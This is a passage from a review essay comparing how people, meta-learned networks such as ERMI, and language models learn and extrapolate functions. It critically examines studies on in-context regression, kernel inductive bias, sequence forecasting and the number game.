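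Learning probably starts simple for curves too. People who learn a quadratic learn its linear part first, and *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) compared networks with ten people on an even simpler starting point, giving the same best guess for every input. But the order of learning doesn't determine extrapolation. A network could learn the hump in the same order as a student and still answer 106 or 177 at an input of 99. The task with the eight bugs also can't test extrapolation, because each feature has only two values and the answer is yes or no.

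Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested something closer to extrapolation, because their learners saw new material at the end. In four experiments and a replication, with 530 people in total, each trial showed seven images and seven numbers in a ring, with one of the images repeated in the centre. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the matching image. Participants weren't told this rule, and could either discover it or memorise which number went with which image.

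What people learned depended on how varied the training images were. When all images were equally common, people later scored 86 per cent on entirely new images, where only the rule helps, and were at chance on a memory test. When a few images dominated, they scored 97 per cent on the memory test and 17 per cent on new images, where chance was 10 per cent. Small transformers switched between memorising images and using the rule at about the same level of variety. On a half-and-half mixture, 62 per cent of transformers and 34 per cent of people learned both the rule and the images. Ordinary feed-forward networks, the type that Xu and colleagues studied, never learned to use the ring.

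People and transformers differed when the varied and repetitive images came in separate blocks. People who saw the varied images first did better on new images than people who saw them last, and both groups remembered the old images equally well. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. A good order did help the networks in the bug experiments, but their training added exceptions gradually and kept the rule throughout.

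The rule in this task, a step of three places round a ring, holds exactly for every new image. A curve isn't guaranteed to follow the same rule beyond its training range, so the result doesn't show that people and transformers would continue a curve alike. It does suggest testing how the variety of training functions affects what a network learns. If the pattern carries over, a network that sees the same few functions repeatedly will memorise them, and one that sees a different function each time will learn to infer a new function from its examples.

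## 2020 to 2026: networks that learn a prior from many functions

A network trained on a different function in every round can learn to infer new functions from examples. This is called meta-learning, and Segert and Cohen used it to train transformers on 320,000 curves. The training functions act like a Bayesian learner's prior, so psychologists have used meta-learning to model people without writing the prior as a formula.

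### Training on a collection of functions

One round of training has four steps:

1. The computer picks a function at random from a collection.
2. It gives the network some input–output pairs from that function, and one new input.
3. The network gives a probability to each possible output. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one.
4. The computer changes the weights slightly to raise the score, then starts again with another function.

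After many rounds, the researchers freeze the weights. The network then learns a new function only by computing an answer from the pairs in its input.

Suppose three quarters of the functions in the collection are y = 2x, and the rest are the same up to an input of 3 but then stay at 6. The network sees the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and has to predict the output at 6. The correct answer is 12 in three quarters of such rounds and 6 in the others. If the network gives 12 a probability of q and 6 the rest, its average score is 0.75 ln q + 0.25 ln(1 − q). This is −0.69 for q = 0.5, −0.56 for q = 0.75 and −0.65 for q = 0.9, and it is highest at exactly q = 0.75. Bayes' rule also gives 0.75, because the three pairs fit both functions equally well and so leave the prior unchanged. If only a tenth of the collection were y = 2x, the best network would give 12 a probability of 0.1 after seeing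 the same pairs.

Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, give a general proof that dates from 1975. Take any set of example pairs, and let p(y) be how often the output y comes next across the whole collection. If the network gives the probabilities q(y) instead, its average score differs from that of p by

Σ p(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y)[q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0,

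because ln t is never more than t − 1. No network can therefore beat p. And p is the posterior predictive distribution of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the make-up of the collection.

The proof is about the best possible network, which training may not find. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it will, and they cite a case in which it didn't. But training can come very close. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a transformer on 100,000 tasks drawn from a Bayesian model they could also compute exactly. On 5,100 new questions, the transformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

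Two other limits matter more for extrapolation. The score is an average over the collection, so examples that the collection rarely produces barely affect it, and the network's predictions for them can be anything. Many networks must also give each prediction as a single bell curve. In the car park example, the best bell curve has a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 2.6, although the correct answer is never 10.5.

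### Learning to infer

Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman gave an early statement of the idea in 2020, for probability problems instead of curves. According to Binz and colleagues, Dasgupta's team trained networks with a limited number of hidden units on many such problems. With one hidden unit, the network made two mistakes that people make. It changed its estimates too little in response to evidence (conservatism), and it neglected base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. These mistakes are hard to explain together because the first gives too much weight to the prior and the second too little.

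*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) draws a further consequence from the 2020 work. People's probability judgments are closer to the Bayesian ideal when a problem resembles ones they meet often, as one would expect if they had learned through practice to make inferences. By the same reasoning, someone who has mostly seen rising lines should extrapolate those well and other functions badly.

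Lucas and colleagues conceded that they couldn't measure how common each kind of function is in the world, which is why Binz and colleagues find their prior hard to justify. Meta-learning needs only sample functions, so researchers don't have to state these frequencies. But someone still has to choose the samples, and that choice determines the frequencies as much as a formula would.

### Ten thousand functions from a language model

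In 2025 Jagadish and colleagues got the functions from Claude 2, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023. They called their model ERMI, for ecologically rational meta-learned inference, where "ecologically rational" means well adapted to a real environment. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues had introduced the method in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), where it explained people's answers in category learning better than seven other models.

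The researchers first asked Claude 2 to name an input and an output for each of 250 function-learning experiments. It mostly chose everyday subjects, such as practice time and skill, or rainfall and crop yield. They then asked it for 20 pairs of numbers for each experiment. The pairs for calorie intake and weight, for example, might include 2,300 with 152 and 1,850 with 143. Repeating this gave them 9,991 tasks.

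They fitted four kinds of function to each task and kept the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. About 75 per cent of the tasks were linear, 12 per cent exponential, 7 per cent quadratic and 6 per cent periodic, and most of the lines were rising. The smaller figures are rough. The periodic function was a sin(bx) + d, which only bends gently when b is small, so some of the tasks counted as periodic may not oscillate.

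Jagadish and colleagues say that this mix mirrors the real world, and they compared it with 60 real datasets. Each dataset had several inputs, and they kept only the one that did best on a statistical test of linear relation. That makes lines more common in the comparison than if they had picked an input at random.

They then trained a transformer to predict each output from the pairs before it. Its input was only numbers, without the names, and it was trained on correct outputs, not human answers. Training used 250,000 batches of 64 tasks, so each task came up about 1,600 times, with its pairs shuffled. Because of the shuffling, each new input usually fell within the range of those already shown. By the 20th pair, it fell outside that range only about one time in ten, so the network got little training in extrapolating from many examples.

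### The five patterns of difficulty

Jagadish and colleagues tested the trained network for five patterns that earlier studies had found in people. They simulated it 100,000 times on functions with random coefficients and reported these errors:

| Comparison | Easier for people | Harder for people |
|---|---|---|
| Rising lines against falling lines | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Functions that keep one direction against those that turn | 0.89 | 1.53 |
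| Non-cyclic against cyclic functions | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| Interpolation against extrapolation | 0.0017 | 0.0022 |

The published numbers support four of the five patterns. The remaining one is that people learn rising lines more easily than rising curves. The figures given for it compare rising lines with falling lines, which tests the first pattern again: the network reached its lowest error after 13.3 trials on rising lines and 14.2 on falling ones. The exponentials in the simulation don't test the remaining pattern either, because they fell as often as they rose.

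The sizes of the errors are also puzzling. All outputs lay between −1 and 1, so always answering 0 would give a mean squared error of at most 1, and an error of 1.55 would be worse than that. The figures are probably on some other scale, so only their order is very informative.

The first three rows are in the order one would expect from any network trained on this collection, because rising lines are its most common function and waves are among its rarest. The more important finding is that Claude 2 produced a collection with these proportions without anyone specifying them.

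### Underestimated lines and a change of scale

ERMI also underestimated lines outside the training range, as people do. The human data came from 14 people in one of Kwantes and Neal's experiments, who learned y = 2.2x + 30 and typed their answers. ERMI's squared error was 0.0043 for inputs below the training range and 0.0003 above it, which agrees with Kwantes and Neal's finding that people's underestimation is reliable only at the low end. The mean squared difference from people's answers was 0.0002 for ERMI and 0.00054 for a second network, which Jagadish and colleagues trained on functions drawn from the Lucas prior.

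Part of this agreement may come from how Jagadish and colleagues prepared the numbers. They rescaled every task so that its values ran from −s to s, with s between 0.1 and 0.5. The two calorie figures above lie on a line with a slope of 0.02 and an offset of 106. If inputs and outputs share the same s, rescaling turns that line, and every other exact rising line, into y = x. Jagadish and colleagues found that the lines in the collection had offsets close to zero and counted this as a match with people's bias, but the match was guaranteed if they fitted the lines after rescaling.

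Rescaling could affect the test in the same way. Suppose Kwantes and Neal's inputs run from 0 to 100 and the outputs from 0 to 250. If both are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the line becomes y = 0.88x + 0.12. A learner biased towards y = x will then answer too low at the bottom of the scale, by up to 0.24, and about right at the top, which is the reported pattern. Rescaling can't account for ERMI's advantage, because the second network learned from numbers rescaled in the same way and matched people less closely. But it does make the underestimation weaker evidence that ERMI learned something about the world from Claude 2's functions.

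There is another problem with the scale. If s was never above 0.5, training included no numbers beyond 0.5, but the test used values from −1 to 1. Some of the network's answers would then be extrapolations in a second sense, because the inputs were of a size that did not appear in training.

### Curves drawn by hand

The most detailed test used the curves that students in Melbourne drew through 24 scatterplots for Little and colleagues. In one version of the plots the points filled the whole area, and in the other they covered 40 per cent of it, which left room to continue the curve. Each network received the same points as the students and predicted the height of the curve at 40 positions. Neither had any parameter fitted to human answers. The table gives the mean squared difference from individual students' drawings, on a scale from −1 to 1:

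| | ERMI | Network trained on the Lucas prior |
|---|---|---|
| Points fill the plot (interpolation) | 0.0171 | 0.0256 |
| Points in the middle only (extrapolation) | 0.0223 | 0.0424 |

In the extrapolation row, ERMI's typical error was about 7 per cent of the plot's height and the other network's about 10 per cent. The error seems to cover the whole drawn curve, including the part that passes through the points, so this row doesn't measure extrapolation alone. It is also hard to know how good 0.0223 is, because a network gives one curve for each plot and the students' drawings differed, so no network could reach zero. The average of the other students' drawings would have been a useful benchmark.

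The second network was the only model compared with ERMI in function learning, and it was a weak baseline. Jagadish and colleagues trained it on 10,000 functions from the Lucas prior, only about 110 of which were quadratics and 11 were other smooth curves. The scatterplots included quadratics and cubics. An exact Gaussian process with the same prior stops predicting a line once enough points deviate from it, but a network can learn to do that only from training examples, and 11 smooth curves are very few.

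ERMI may have won only because a quarter of its training functions were curved. A third network, trained on any invented mixture with a similar share of curves, would have tested this. The comparison also left out EXAM, ALM, POLE and the exact Gaussian process, although the researchers did compare ERMI with several established models of category learning. The general claim that ERMI outperforms established models therefore has little support in function learning.

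The drawings also can't show whether ERMI matches the spread of human answers, because the comparison used only one predicted value for each position. ERMI outputs a mean and a standard deviation, so, like the network in the car park example, it could not represent people who split between two continuations.

### Whether the functions describe the world

Jagadish and colleagues argue that much of human learning is an adaptation to the problems people meet in everyday life. Their evidence is that a learner that is nearly optimal on tasks generated by Claude 2 behaves like people. The argument depends on those tasks resembling the world, but there are reasons they might resemble people's expectations instead.

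Claude 2 learned from text that people wrote. If people expect most relations to be rising lines, they will tend to describe them that way, and a language model will learn to do the same. A network trained on its output would then share people's expectations even if those expectations were wrong. The prompts may have strengthened this effect, since both began "I am a psychologist who wants to run a function learning experiment". Claude 2's training text presumably included descriptions of such experiments, and psychologists have mostly used lines, exponentials, quadratics and waves in them. The second prompt also asked for outputs that were predictable from the inputs, which many real quantities aren't.

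The choice of language model also matters. When Jagadish and colleagues had GPT-4 generate category-learning tasks, it often spread the inputs evenly and used simple rules, such as whether the sum of two features exceeds a third. Its tasks were statistically close to those from a prior that researchers had written by hand. Jagadish and colleagues chose Claude 2 because its tasks were more varied. This was reasonable, but the two models represented the same environment differently even though both had learned from human text, and variety alone doesn't show which was more accurate.

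A collection of measured quantities would be a better test than invented ones, though 60 datasets are probably too few to train on. Exponential growth might also distinguish between the two explanations, because people underestimate it even though the world contains plenty of growth and human text contains the correct formula for compound interest.

The source of the prior matters less to someone who wants a network to continue patterns as people intend. A prior taken from human descriptions could even be better, because it would include people's mistaken expectations, such as those of the Canadians who underestimated compound inflation, along with their correct ones. Whether a network should reproduce those mistakes depends on the task.

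All the function-learning tests used one input. Jagadish and colleagues had Claude 2 write tasks with two and four inputs, but used them to train networks that choose between two options. In those tasks, 79 per cent of the inputs rose with the output when the prompt didn't mention direction. People in a 2012 experiment by Lucas and colleagues recognised a maximum or a difference of two inputs from examples along a single line, and this work doesn't show whether ERMI would extend such functions in the same way.

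### Adding human answers

Jagadish and colleagues suggested training ERMI further on human answers to find out what adaptation to the environment doesn't explain. In August 2026 Lake and colleagues did something similar in four concept-learning tasks, none of which involved curves. They trained a transformer on samples from a Bayesian model, then on people's answers until its predictions for answers it hadn't been trained on stopped improving.

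In one task, a hidden program produces certain numbers from 1 to 100, and people judge which other numbers it would produce. The researchers trained on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers and tested on 51 others. The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the share of people who said yes. A network trained on both the samples and the human answers reached 0.81. One trained on the human answers alone reached only 0.54, because there were too few answers to learn from without a prior.

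The second stage also changed how much weight the network gave to different patterns. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigned a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and 0.05 to "even numbers". People mostly overlooked the multiples of 6, and after the network was trained on their answers, its predictions corresponded to a weight of 0.46 on even numbers. It became more like people partly by giving less weight to a more specific pattern that fitted the data.

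The same procedure might work for curves. In Lake and colleagues' smallest task, eight answers from each of 166 people were enough to improve the network's predictions for new people on a new problem. The Melbourne drawings are a larger set, and the Lucas prior could supply as many training functions as necessary.

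## 2022 to 2026: language models that predict functions from examples

Claude 2 wrote the functions that ERMI learned from, but a language model can also predict a function's outputs itself. A researcher gives the model example pairs as text, followed by a new input, and the model writes its prediction as the next number. The model's weights stay the same, so it can learn about the function only from the examples in its input. This is called in-context learning.

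A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, turned these into probabilities for numbers. Suppose a model sees the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the new input 6. It gives "1" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, "2" a probability of 0.9 as the second, and a marker that ends the number a probability of 0.95 as the third. The answer 12 then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The end marker matters because 120 also begins with 12. Researchers can also sample many answers and look at their spread. The distribution can have any shape. When the examples came from a process with two likely outputs, Llama 3 70B gave probability to both, whereas ERMI predicts a single bell curve, which can't represent two separate likely outputs.

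When the examples and instructions determine the answer, a language model's predictions test whether it can find the function. When many functions still fit, the predictions show which one the model uses by default. A model could find any line from 50 examples and still default to a function few people would choose when given only two.

### Finding the function

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer by meta-learning on 32 million random linear functions, each with 20 inputs and one output. They scaled the error so that always answering zero would score 1. After 20 examples of a new function, just enough to determine it, the transformer's error was 0.02, and after 40 it was 0.0006. Recalling the most similar function from training would have given an error of about 0.2, so the transformer must have worked out the new function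 from the examples. Its predictions stayed accurate for inputs up to about twice as far from zero as typical training inputs, and slowly got worse beyond that. But it had trained only on linear functions, so the experiment didn't test how it would choose between a line and a curve.

Ordinary language models can do regression without this special training. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested 12 of them, giving each 50 examples of a function and one new input. In a task where the output was a linear function of one of three inputs, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, against 0.12 for linear regression, which assumes the function is linear. The error was 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. On a new function made of a rising line plus two waves, eight of the ten best methods were language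 models. The language models did less well on functions computed by random neural networks.

Requeima and colleagues compared Mixtral 8×7B, an open model, with a Gaussian process on 12 kinds of function. The GP used an RBF kernel fitted to the data. Mixtral's average error was the same or lower on eight of the 12. It was less than half the GP's on the line, the logarithm and the exponential, but higher on a sine wave and on a line plus a cosine. (The order of the examples mattered too. Mixtral predicted best when the researchers sorted them by distance from the new input.)

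Both studies mainly measure ability, and the first hardly tests extrapolation. When 50 examples and one new input all come at random from the same range, the new input falls above or below all the examples only about 4 per cent of the time.

### Default choices when many functions fit

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, found that GPT-3 had a strong bias towards rising functions with positive outputs. They then gave it five "machines" in a row, each with five input-output pairs from a falling line with a slope near −2 and an intercept near −100. Before each machine, they asked GPT-3 for outputs at 20 evenly spaced inputs and fed each answer back to it as if it were data. At first its answers were positive and rose with the input. After two machines they were negative and fell, and after three the intercept was also about right.

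GPT-3's initial bias resembles that of the people in the 2007 chains, and practice changed people's expectations too. Coda-Forno and colleagues report that GPT-3 did at least as well as a Bayesian linear regression on the first machine, but the regression was a weak baseline because its prior for the intercept had a standard deviation of 1, while the true value was near −100.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, tested default choices more directly by giving models very few points. Their seven models include GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, which are much newer than those in the other studies here. In most conditions they asked about each new input in a separate prompt, so the model couldn't see its other answers, and allowed only a number as the answer. The answers still tended to lie on a single smooth curve. When the prompt said nothing about the type of function, the predictions were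 often linear or at least monotonic, and GPT-4o produced such trends even with no examples.

A short description of the function changed this default. Given the same points, a model predicted more accurately when told the correct type of function and less accurately when told the wrong type. Telling it only that the function was not a straight line had little effect on accuracy.

Another experiment gave the models two points and told them that the function was a bell curve or an S-shaped curve. Many such curves pass through two points, but GPT-4o's bell curves rarely rose above 1 and usually had the points on opposite sides of the peak. Warning the models that many functions could fit the points widened the spread of their answers, while an irrelevant warning about the colour and smell of food had little effect. Without the relevant warning, the models' uncertainty often had little relation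 to how much the possible curves disagreed, or was higher where the curves disagreed less. The spread of a model's answers can therefore depend on one sentence in the prompt, which makes it hard to compare with the spread of people's answers.

Lei and Cooper also asked about inputs from 10 to 10,000 after showing two points between −5 and 5. The answers went to about zero for bell curves and roughly continued the line for linear functions. Any bell curve of ordinary width is almost zero at 10,000, and two points determine a line. This is a good test of ability, but it doesn't show which type of function a model assumes by default, because the prompt named the type.

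Asking a model to name the type of curve is a poor substitute for asking it to predict numbers, because its answers can be inconsistent. In some of Lei and Cooper's examples, the model's numerical answers formed a rising line, but it labelled the pattern "unclear". In another, the points rose, but the model called them a falling line. Vacareanu and colleagues also found that models' explanations sometimes didn't match their predictions.

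Lei and Cooper revealed 20 points of a function to language models one at a time, in different orders. The models' final predictions depended on the order, while a Gaussian process makes the same final prediction whatever the order. The models' confidence also fell for a while before it recovered, although each new point can only rule out functions.

### The same points with a description

People continue the same numbers differently depending on what the numbers measure, and so do language models. Requeima and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B two points and had it forecast the next 50 steps, changing only the text before the points. When the text described the points as daily temperatures in Montreal in January, about half of the predicted probability lay below zero, but when the month was May, most of it lay above zero. When the text described stock prices, the model predicted only positive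 values. When the text also stated that the price would reach zero on day 30, the forecasts reached zero on that day.

The model reproduced the actual seasonal patterns of monthly rainfall in San Diego and Singapore. It must have recalled these patterns, because the two points it was given could not have supplied them. But for San Diego, the typical forecast stayed too close to the two given values and missed the true monthly level.

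Labels also helped Mixtral predict house prices. Given ten examples, it could use numbers such as income and floor area to improve its predictions only when the prompt labelled them.

### Functions drawn from known kernels

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues used Gaussian processes to measure language models' inductive bias. They drew 200 functions from each of four kernels, which were an RBF kernel and a Matérn kernel with ν = ½, each with length-scales of 1 and 8. The Matérn kernels give very jagged curves. Inputs were random numbers from 0 to 29, and some versions of the task had two, three or four inputs. The models were given between 0 and 49 noisy examples, then one new input, and had to answer with only a number.

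Akata and colleagues mainly tested three sizes of Qwen-3, an open family of models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. They compared the models' errors with those of a GP using the kernel that had generated the function, and with the expected error of a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. With more examples, the Qwen models' errors came close to the GP's and were well below the copying rule's. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. Other families did worse. Llama 3.1 70B beat the copying rule only occasionally, and the larger of two Mistral models was much worse than the smaller.

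The copying rule is a weak baseline. Akata and colleagues gave both the functions and the noise a variance of 0.001. With those values, someone who knew the function exactly would still have an average error of about 0.025 because of the noise, and always answering zero would give about 0.036. Copying a neighbour can't do better than 0.036, because it adds the neighbour's noise to the new point's. A model could therefore match or beat the rule without learning anything about the function. Coming close to the GP on smooth functions is better evidence of learning, because the GP's error there is well below 0.036.

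Akata and colleagues were impressed that errors were about the same with four inputs as with one. A simpler explanation is that 49 examples give little information about a function of four inputs, so even the GP can do little better than predicting zero. On some functions, the models also did better than the GP after a few examples. A GP with the right settings should not do worse on average, so the GP used for comparison may not have been quite the best possible learner.

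### Whether the models expect rough functions

Akata and colleagues inferred the language models' inductive bias from their answers, much as Wilson and colleagues had inferred people's from their continuations. For each kernel, they computed a GP's predictive distribution from the examples and averaged the log probability density it gave to the language model's answers. For functions of one input, every Qwen model's answers were most likely under the roughest kernel and least likely under the smoothest. Gemma and Llama models gave the same result. Akata and colleagues say that people, by contrast, favour smooth functions.

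The method itself favours rough kernels, because a rough kernel usually makes wider predictions. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel both predict 0, the smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.03 and the rough one with 0.3. An answer of 0.1 then has a log density of −2.97 under the smooth kernel and 0.23 under the rough one.

Akata and colleagues checked for this effect by scoring the predictions of GPs in the same way. Even a GP with an RBF kernel, predicting functions drawn from that kernel, appeared to favor rough functions. This should not normally happen when a GP is scored under its own settings, because its prediction is the peak of its predictive distribution. The GPs used for scoring seem to have had different settings from the ones that made the predictions. Their prior variance was 1, a thousand times the variance of the functions in the experiment.

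The size of the scores also suggests that a few bad answers had a large effect. For the 8-billion model on smooth functions, the average log density under the RBF kernel with length-scale 8 was −6,390, which corresponds to a typical distance of 113 standard deviations from the GP's prediction. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, a small share of answers far from the prediction can dominate the average.

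Akata and colleagues then tried a correction that adds the same extra variance, estimated from the data, to every kernel's predictions. With the correction, the models' answers became more likely under smoother kernels for some functions. The only part of the finding that held up was that the answers fitted short length-scales better than long ones.

By contrast, the best-fitting kernel was smoother for functions of two inputs, and it was the RBF kernel for three and four. Akata and colleagues suggest that the models are biased toward more regular functions when there are more inputs. But with four inputs, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores averaged between −0.75 and −0.88 per answer. A scoring GP that had learned nothing from the examples would give about −0.92 to any answer near zero, so these scores provide very little information about the model.

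### Changing the bias by training

Akata and colleagues also trained the models further on smooth functions, drawn from the RBF kernel with length-scale 8, adjusting a small set of added weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct output. In reinforcement learning, it produces an answer and gets a reward that is higher the closer the answer is. Both reduced the error on new functions. The table shows the 8-billion model's average log density under the smooth kernel after 2,000 training steps:

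| Functions in the test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Supervised training moved the model's answers closer to the smooth kernel only when the functions were smooth, while reinforcement learning did so for both kinds of function. Akata and colleagues take this as some evidence that reinforcement learning teaches something more general. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the effect on smooth functions was small. Its score worsened slightly from −3,500 to −3,690 with supervised training and improved to −3,320 with reinforcement learning.

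These scores can change even if the model still expects the same functions. When Akata and colleagues trained a Llama model in the same way, its answers became more likely under every kernel, including rough ones, which they think happened because training made the answers less noisy. Some of the improvement in the Qwen models could have the same cause, although Akata and colleagues consider those models well calibrated from the start.

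Even a perfect version of this analysis would not show how language models extrapolate, because the test inputs came from the same range as the examples. The analysis also left out linear and periodic kernels, so it could not detect a preference for lines or waves, the main preference psychologists have found in people. No people took part. The claim that people favour smooth functions rests on earlier work, but in Segert and Cohen's experiment most people chose continuations as rough as the curve they saw.

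### Sequences of numbers

Forecasting a sequence is closer to extrapolation, because the next value always lies beyond the data. Language models can do this for simple patterns. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) examines the internal computations a small model uses to continue number sequences. It describes a procedure that starts with the differences between neighbouring numbers. For 9, 15, 21, both differences are 6, so the next number is 27.

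For noisy sequences there is a comparison with people on the same task. Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) had people forecast a series in which each value is

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + noise.

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a high or low value that carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the best forecasts after a value of 10 are 5 and then 2.5. Someone who acts as if ρ were 0.8 forecasts 8 and then 6.4. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it was, so they expected high and low values to last longer than they did.

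Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave this task to six language models. Each saw a plot of 40 past values and forecast the next two, then forecast again after seeing each new value. Three smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made the same mistake as people. Their larger counterparts, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made forecasts with about the right ρ. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

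The results were different for forecasts of real share prices. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) reports that past returns influenced people's and ChatGPT's forecasts in similar ways, but that ChatGPT relied even more on the most recent returns. It also extrapolated recent gains most strongly, which people did not. Share prices have no known rule like Afrouzi's, and the model had presumably been trained on a lot of people's writing about them.

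### The number game

The most detailed recent comparison of default choices uses the number game, a task from Lake and colleagues' work in which people see a few example numbers and judge which others belong with them. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reports that people who have seen only the number 16 rate 64 as about 50 per cent likely to belong. Many sets contain 16, so this rating depends almost entirely on inductive bias.

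*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used existing human judgments about 255 groups of one to four numbers and asked OpenAI's o1-mini the same questions ten times each, then fitted a Bayesian model to both sets of answers. The Bayesian model's hypotheses are mathematical rules, such as "multiples of 5", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". It gives more weight to smaller sets, because a small set that contains the examples would have been more likely to produce them, and it averages over all the hypotheses that fit the examples.

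The clearest difference came with a single example. People extended it to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a rule with it, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With three examples, both followed rules. The table shows how far versions of the Bayesian model were from each, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

| Version of the model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, fitted | 0.30 | 0.49 |
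| No preference for small sets | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses no prior, only fit to the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version describes o1-mini best, and a single example shows why. If the learner has seen only 15, the set containing just that number gives it a probability of 1, while the set of the 20 multiples of 5 up to 100 gives it 1/20. Without a prior that makes such a small set implausible, the learner always chooses the set containing only 15 and doesn't generalise at all.

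Bazigaran and Sohn also conclude that o1-mini relies more on rules than people do. In the fitted full model, rules had all of the prior weight for o1-mini and 90 per cent for people. This difference is modest and comes from a model that fits o1-mini poorly. A learner with only rules in its prior would generalize from 15 to other multiples, which o1-mini didn't do. The conclusion is more convincing for groups of two or more numbers, where people also accepted numbers close to the examples and o1-mini mostly followed the rule.

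The other models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All of these models are now old, and the prompt encouraged a direct yes-or-no answer.

Language models sometimes resemble people more closely than this. In *logical rule learning*, people work out from examples which combination of features decides a category. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that a tuned language model's course of learning matched people's better than any existing Bayesian model's did. The Bayesian model learned more of the rules, including some that people generally failed to learn, but it often learned them in a way that people don't.

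### The missing comparison

No published study seems to give people and current language models the same curves to extrapolate. Lei and Cooper tested recent models but no people. Bini and colleagues compared older models with people on noisy sequences. The number game has no continuous output, so it does not test curve extrapolation.

Researchers already have most of what they need for such a study. For example, they could compare the students' drawings from Melbourne with a model's answers for the same points. Iterated learning also works with language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) ran chains with GPT-4 on questions that earlier chains had used to estimate human priors, such as how long people live and how long cakes bake. None of those questions involved a function, so the paper doesn't show whether a chain of language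 models would settle on a rising line, as most of the human chains did in 2007.
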